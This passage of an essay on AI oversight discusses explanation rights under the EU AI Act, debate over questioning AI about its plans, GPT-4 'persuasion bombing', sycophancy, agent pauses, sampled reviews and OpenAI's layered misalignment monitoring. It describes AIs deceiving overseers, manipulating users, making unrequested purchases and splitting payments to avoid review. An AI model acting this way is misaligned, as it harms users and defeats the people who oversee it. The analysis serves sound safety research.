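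The start date is hard to determine. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the general date of application and December 2, 2027 as the date for the rules on this group of high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones most of the chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone could use the right successfully before then.

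Many existing systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the transitional rules that Eduverse reproduces, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A person can use either right only if they know that an automated system was involved. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people this, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for that duty. Until the duty applies, a rejected applicant may not know that there is an AI decision to ask about.

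Preference anticipation matters less here than in decision support, because a credit system doesn't usually try to please the applicant, and a refusal is unwelcome even to someone who expected it. These rights do little to catch mistakes that look like good news. Suppose an applicant's record should earn her a €10,000 loan at 6% a year, but the system wrongly sets the rate at 9%. She will pay about €300 more in the first year, but she may be so relieved to get the loan that she doesn't ask about the rate. In hiring, a system may overrate the successful candidate. Rejected candidates can ask about their own scores, but the mistake is in the successful candidate's score, and that candidate has no wish to ask about it.

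A lender that counted requests for explanations would learn only about wrongful refusals. If its system wrongly refused 100 people and wrongly approved another 100, and 5% of those wrongly refused asked why, the lender would receive five questions about the refusals and probably none about the approvals. The lender could even reduce the number of questions by approving more people on worse terms.

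BEUC's position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for organisations to explain significant automated decisions without waiting for a request. That would reach people who were wrongly approved, if they read the explanation. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, also wants organisations to give reasons quickly when they refuse to explain a decision, and explanations to be detailed enough to support a complaint to a regulator. The paper gives no figures on how often people use these rights, which would help show how much difference automatic explanations could make.

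### Questioning an AI about its plans

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI systems would have people examine a system's plans or reasoning before letting it act. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), by John Wentworth, argues that overseers could find nothing alarming in the reasoning and still approve a catastrophe. People wiped out the Hawaii chaff flower by building things near it, without thinking about the plant. An AI could likewise kill people as a side effect of some large project without ever thinking about killing them, so its overseers would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan for themselves.

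In a comment on the post, Buck suggests asking the AI directly, every five minutes if necessary, whether it is misaligned and whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Buck expects an AI to be able to answer correctly well before it is powerful enough to cause such a disaster. A wrong answer would then probably be deliberate, which would mean the AI had been thinking about deception after all.

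johnswentworth replies that, first of all, "nobody asks those questions", mainly because organisations of more than ten people are dysfunctional by default. Buck and another commenter, Ramana Kumar, both disagree. They seem to be right that this is the weaker part of the case. An organisation can have software put the same questions to an AI every five minutes, whether or not anything looks odd, so these questions don't depend on surprise. Someone still has to pay attention to the answers, and the permission prompts in coding agents show how badly that can go.

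A more serious objection is that people don't know what to ask. As johnswentworth points out, asking whether people will be happy with a plan misses effects that they would never notice but would object to if they did. Asking the AI what else to ask doesn't solve this, because the overseers would need to know what matters to judge its suggestions. The traveller has the same difficulty on a small scale. If she asks whether she will be happy with the 11:00 flight, the assistant can truthfully say yes. To find out whether it spent money unnecessarily, she would have to ask about that specifically.

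As the assistant gets better at predicting a user's reaction, the general question becomes less useful. Its "yes" predicts her approval more reliably, but she learns no more from it than before about the things she won't see.

Users also need an answer that reflects what the AI knows. At the time of the discussion, a language model such as GPT-3 would answer a question about its own alignment by predicting the text likely to come next. johnswentworth expects training to change the form of this problem without removing it, since nobody knows how to train an AI to look up the answer in its own picture of the world and report it. The commenter leogao distinguishes three situations in which a truthful answer would help to different degrees.

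| What the AI knows about the harm | What a truthful answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| It intends the harm as a means to something else | The harm, but the AI has a reason to lie |
| It foresees the harm as a side effect and doesn't care | The harm |
| It doesn't foresee the harm | Nothing |

Other commenters doubt that a dangerous AI could avoid thinking about people. Rohin Shah argues that, as long as people can switch an AI off, it has to reject easy plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. If it rejects them because people would notice, it is already thinking about how to deceive people. If training has taught it never to consider such plans, overseers might have seen that happen. Kaj Sotala adds that people influence the world so much that a superintelligence would hardly plan to take over the world without considering them. johnswentworth thinks an AI could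 be so much more capable than people that their resistance would barely matter to it.

William_S, a commenter, makes the most practical suggestion, which is to train an AI to criticise plans. It would receive a reward of 1 if people were unhappy with a plan's outcome after reading the criticism, and 0 otherwise. This would reward the AI for telling the traveller about the free transfer she could have had, even if she did not think to ask. But it would equally reward the AI for turning her against a good flight. William_S acknowledges this problem, calling it "hard but potentially tractable", and suggests having AI systems debate or evaluate the criticisms.

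In this exchange, researchers argue without experimental evidence about systems more capable than any that existed in 2022. But the claim about not knowing what to ask has some support from ordinary users. Molaei and colleagues found that car passengers struggled to ask about everything that mattered, even just after watching the incident.

### How many people have to ask

The table ranks the arrangements from most to least reliant on surprise, based on judgment rather than measurement. The table lists ratings and complaints separately because they failed in such different ways with GPT-4o.

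| Arrangement | What usually starts it | Who has to act | If users rarely ask or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations on request | Surprise or disagreement | Each user, for each mistake | It catches almost nothing |
| Complaints | Surprise or visible harm | A few of the affected users | It can still catch common, obvious faults |
| Legal rights | An unwelcome decision | Each affected person | Most errors stand, but one case can change the rules |
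| Ratings | An invitation to rate, or habit | Many users | It still runs, but measures approval |
| Scheduled questions to an AI | A timetable | A small team | Nothing changes |

Legal rights rank below complaints because a person can want reasons for a refusal she fully expected. Unlike a button in an app, a legal right can also affect other people's cases when someone uses it. The Austrian customer's dispute was over €10 a month, but the Court of Justice of the European Union notes that its ruling binds other EU courts that face a similar issue. Other customers still have to ask about their own refusals, but they now have a better idea of what they can demand.

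Scheduled questions are the only arrangement in the table that would continue unchanged if every user stopped asking questions. Their weakness is that a small team has to think of the right questions for everyone, including questions about harms no user has reported.

### Whether asking exposes the mistake

All of this depends on people finding the mistakes they look into. The hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. After each applicant, participants said on a five-point scale how far the AI system's score differed from what they expected. Their answers averaged 2.74 for accurate scores and 3.36 for inaccurate ones. Participants' own ratings of the applicants differed from accurate scores by about 15 points out of 100, and from inaccurate ones by about 27.

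Hunsicker and colleagues estimated that 5.3 points of this 12-point difference, or about 43%, came about through violated expectations. The rest remained after they accounted for how unexpected the scores seemed. This doesn't mean that people caught the remaining errors in some other way, because someone who ignored the scores and judged each applicant from the CV would also give ratings further from wrong scores than from right ones. Participants also gave their own rating before saying whether the score was what they had expected, so some may have called a score unexpected because they had just disagreed with it.

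The explanations in this experiment were bar charts showing how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English lowering the score, but the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English, so anyone who compared the two could see that something was wrong.

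The charts had no detectable effect on how unexpected the wrong scores seemed. But participants who saw them felt they understood the system better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), which may be why they stayed closer to its wrong scores. Hunsicker and colleagues also suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may convince people. They collected the data in 2022 and tested only this kind of chart. They also showed the charts automatically, whereas someone who asks for an explanation because she suspects a mistake might read it more critically.

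People who are suspicious of an AI system's answer do ask about it, but the reply may not help them. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh reports on research by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, who logged 4,339 prompts from 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many tested its suggestions by asking it to clarify or justify them.

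The replies usually defended the original recommendation, and did so more strongly the harder the consultants pushed. At first GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. After further challenges, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be open, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the replies mixed more kinds of appeal, including claims about the model's credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They recommend that people check facts outside the chat, where the system can't respond with more persuasion.

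The study deserves some caution. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two figures. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that stood by its recommendation may have done nothing worse than a student who defends a reasonable choice against a professor. Walsh describes GPT-4's replies but doesn't say how many consultants it persuaded to make a bad decision.

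GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 was nearly the opposite fault, but it could have left users just as badly informed. Challenging an answer helps a user find out whether she is right only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. She can't find out from a model that agrees with every objection or from one that resists every objection.

Researchers could measure how well a system's response to a challenge indicates whether its answer was wrong by challenging right and wrong answers in the same words. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer 20% of the time and, when challenged, backs down on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If it backs down, the probability that the answer was wrong rises to 43%, and if it stands firm, the probability falls to 11%. If it backed down equally often on right and wrong answers, the probability would stay at 20%, however many times the user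 challenged it.

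## What can prompt scrutiny when nothing surprises the user?

The traveller won't ask about her needless $240 ticket, because she expected the 11:00 flight. Something other than surprise has to prompt scrutiny. She could make her own choice before seeing the assistant's, or the assistant could pause to consult her or explain itself without being asked. Someone could also review some of its actions, or have another AI model monitor them.

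These approaches differ in who decides which actions deserve attention. If the assistant decides, the same gap in its knowledge that causes a mistake can also keep it from flagging the mistake for review.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *commit-first* design makes users record their own judgement before they see the system's. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people so that they think a suggestion through before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Doctors, for example, may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

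A commit-first design can prompt scrutiny even when the system's answer doesn't seem odd, because users only have to see that it differs from their own. That difference made people reconsider in the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to rely on AI advice when it was wrong, but that people disliked the designs that worked best. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most inclined to leave decisions to a machine and so most in need of help.

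Most disagreements may also be false alarms. At the error rates in the dropout experiment, participants would disagree with 175 wrong suggestions and 253 right ones in every 1,000 decisions, assuming their errors were unrelated to the system's. Even a commit-first design that works can't expose a mistake that the user also makes.

Preference anticipation makes this worse. A system that learns to predict its user's answers will agree with her more often when she is wrong, so the two will share more errors. If it predicted her perfectly, it would never disagree with her.

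The design also depends on which question the user answers first. If the traveller writes down "the 11:00 flight", the assistant's booking matches her answer. She would see a difference only if she also wrote down the price she expected and the assistant reported the price. Choosing every flight herself also means doing much of the work she wanted to delegate, so commit-first designs suit a few important decisions better than many small ones.

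### Pauses that the agent starts

An agent can also stop and consult its user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also found that Claude Code's pauses increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks got harder. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

The reasons for stopping matter as much as the number of stops. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get a password or other access (12%), and get approval for an action (11%). Offering a choice would save the traveller money if the assistant asked whether she would rather queue for a free move or pay $240 now.

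But the assistant will offer that choice only if it treats the money as a reason to pause. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In the figures, Claude pauses more on hard tasks, but an easy task, such as buying a plane ticket, can still cause harm.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) work out mathematically when people can safely leave this decision to an agent. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it.

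| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can allow the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can correct an action only if the agent asks. If it plays, the action goes ahead even when the human is overseeing.

The paper's main result, the Local Alignment Theorem, concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. Under two assumptions, if the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

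The first assumption is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, a single quantity Φ, the potential, tracks the effect of any change that one player makes alone. Each player's *value*, the total reward that the player can expect, then has two parts:

agent's value = Φ + a part that the agent's own choices can't change

human's value = Φ + *U*, a part that the human's own choices can't change

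The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in *U*. If switching from asking to playing doesn't lower the agent's value, it can't lower Φ. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call *ask-burden*, is that the switch doesn't lower *U* either, so the human's value can't fall.

The theorem depends mostly on these assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is obvious, since whatever helps one helps the other. The ask-burden assumption could also fail if being asked has benefits. An assistant that asks about fares teaches the traveller how it makes decisions, which might help her catch a later mistake.

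Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step. If an agent gains by switching to play, the switch can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so even a difference of 0.1 per step would allow a loss of 40 points.

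They tested the idea in a simulation. An agent first learned an efficient route across a grid of 225 squares. The researchers then forbade a random quarter of the open squares, without retraining the agent's route-finding. Two learning programs made the choices in the game, one for the agent and one for the human. Both lost 50 points whenever the agent made a forbidden move, 0.1 whenever it asked, and 0.05 whenever the human oversaw. If the agent asked and the human oversaw, a random safe move replaced the planned one.

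Violations fell to zero during training. The programs learned to ask and oversee near forbidden squares and to leave the agent alone elsewhere. The agent still reached its goal, though less efficiently.

Asking and overseeing together subtract 0.15 points. If we ignore the effects on later moves, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.15/50, or 0.3%. An agent trained with these rewards would ask about even quite unlikely violations, but only of rules that somebody had written down. If nobody had listed "buying a ticket when a free move is available" as a violation, the purchase would carry no penalty and asking would still subtract 0.1 points, so the agent would learn not to ask.

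The simulation also involved no real people, and the agent broke the rules many times while it learned. Overman and Bayati say that real systems would need a safe place to practise. They also worry that an overseer who knows less than the agent might be able to prevent a disaster only by halting the task, which could discourage the agent from asking.

### Explanations that nobody requested

An agent that doesn't pause can still explain its reasons without being asked. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot fetching a screw for a gearbox kit while an experimenter interfered, for example by moving the screw bin. Each participant saw three versions of the robot. One said only that it could not complete its task. A *reactive* version failed and then named the step that had gone wrong. A *proactive* version checked its assumptions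 as it worked, such as where the screw was, and explained the problem before attempting a step that would probably fail.

Participants rated the proactive robot as more intelligent and trustworthy than the reactive one, and its explanations as clearer and better timed. But its explanations contained more information. The reactive robot might report that it couldn't pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one, whereas the proactive robot could report why it couldn't detect one. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from explaining early.

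It also measured people's opinions of the robot, not whether they caught its mistakes. An explanation that makes a robot seem more trustworthy could even lead people to check it less.

The researchers had added the assumption checks by hand, so the robot could warn only about problems that somebody had anticipated, but it didn't have to judge for itself what was important. A designer could likewise have the traveller's assistant check the assumption that changing a flight after a cancellation is free, and report whenever it is false.

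Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, propose several signs that a system could use to decide when to explain itself without being asked. They haven't tested these signs, and some would work better than others when nothing surprises the user.

- *Confusion.* A robot could look for lowered eyebrows, or listen for "um", which marks more uncertainty than "uh". A user who sees nothing wrong would show none of these signs.
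- *The agent's own uncertainty.* The agent would explain why its decision might be unreliable. This fails when the agent is confident and wrong.
- *Conflicting beliefs.* The agent would compare what the user believes with what it believes, and explain the difference.

The traveller believes that the airline moved her for free, while the assistant has a record of the purchase. A system that looked for such conflicts could tell her about the ticket even though she suspected nothing. To do this, it would need a good model of what she believes, which would also help it anticipate her preferences and avoid surprising her.

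Whether a booking assistant told users unwelcome news would depend on its training. If users gave lower ratings to bookings that came with such news, training on those ratings could teach the assistant to leave it out. A fixed rule, such as reporting every payment, would be harder to distort but would produce more messages.

People also have to read what the system tells them unprompted, and most participants in the dropout experiment missed the hidden instruction. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A message that reads "I bought a new ticket for $240" is easier to check than a paragraph about why the 11:00 flight suits her schedule.

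### Reviewing a sample

A random review doesn't require anyone to suspect a problem. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are harmful, and its user questions none of them, as in (b) of the four ways questions could fall. Thoroughly checking a random 5% of the actions, or 50, would find 50 × 0.04 = 2 of the harmful ones on average and miss the other 38.

So a small sample is a poor way to catch individual mistakes, but a better way to find out whether there is a problem at all. The table compares this assistant with a safer one, which takes four harmful actions in 1,000.

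| Result of checking 50 random actions | 40 harmful in 1,000 | 4 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions found, on average | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of finding none | 12% | 81% |
| Average saving, at $240 per harm | $480 | $48 |

If the user initially thought she was equally likely to have either assistant, and the sample contained no harmful actions, she could be about 87% sure that she had the safer one (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.12)). At a dollar per check, the review would cost $50. It would be well worth the money for the first assistant and would roughly break even for the second.

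These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful action she checks. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who did no better would find roughly one harmful action for every four samples. Reviewers therefore need to do more than click "OK" for a review to be good. An organisation could plant a few known mistakes in the sample to measure how many its reviewers miss.

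The reviewer also needs a complete record to sample from. The assistant's own summaries might describe the traveller's purchase only as "moved to the 11:00 flight", leaving out the $240 that her card statement would show.

Reviewing the actions with the highest stakes can find more harmful ones with the same effort. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions spend more than $100, and 20 of the 40 harmful actions are among them. Checking those 50 would find 20 harmful actions, ten times as many as a random sample of 50 would find on average. But a user who checked only actions above $100 would never check the other 20 harmful ones, however often the assistant repeated them.

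Some kinds of high-stakes action may be rare enough for people to check them all. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything that happened after them, so the true share may differ. Plenty of harmful actions, including many purchases, are reversible if somebody notices them in time.

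The rule for measuring stakes should use facts that the agent doesn't control. If the agent labels its own actions as important or unimportant, the review depends on its judgement again. The amount on a card statement is safer, though an agent that learned to avoid reviews might split a purchase into two smaller ones. The agent can't avoid a random sample, because it can't predict which actions will be chosen. A sensible review would therefore cover every large payment and a few other actions chosen at random.

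### Monitoring by other people or models

Checking every action would catch more than checking a sample, but few people have the time, so companies increasingly use AI models to do it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring agents inside the company. The first layer uses *activation probes*, which check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The next layers are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds.

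A monitor like this can work even if the agent doesn't ask for help and the user notices nothing. But it flags only what it classifies as suspicious, and people who see only the flagged cases depend on that classification. If the monitor and the agent were trained on similar data, they may miss the same problems. A monitor designed to detect theft or sabotage would probably not flag the traveller's ticket, since buying tickets is part of the assistant's job. To catch the mistake, it would need information about the airline's offer of a free move.

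According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said an earlier version of its monitoring had found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the system missed in open-ended real use.

Harmful actions that a monitor misses are hard to count because they are rare among the actions it lets through. Suppose 40 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 30 of them with no false alarms. The remaining 970 actions include 10 harmful ones, and someone would have to check about 250 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of finding even one. OpenAI therefore also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what the system should find. It also audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. Tests with known answers show how well a monitor finds the kinds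 of harm included in them, while audits of ordinary traffic can turn up other kinds.

Some monitoring still depends on users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. This can detect a complaint mid-conversation, even if the user never presses a feedback button. It could find the traveller's 6:00 flight, because she typed "why?" and changed the booking. It would have little evidence of a problem with the $240 ticket, because she glanced at the new time and went back to work.
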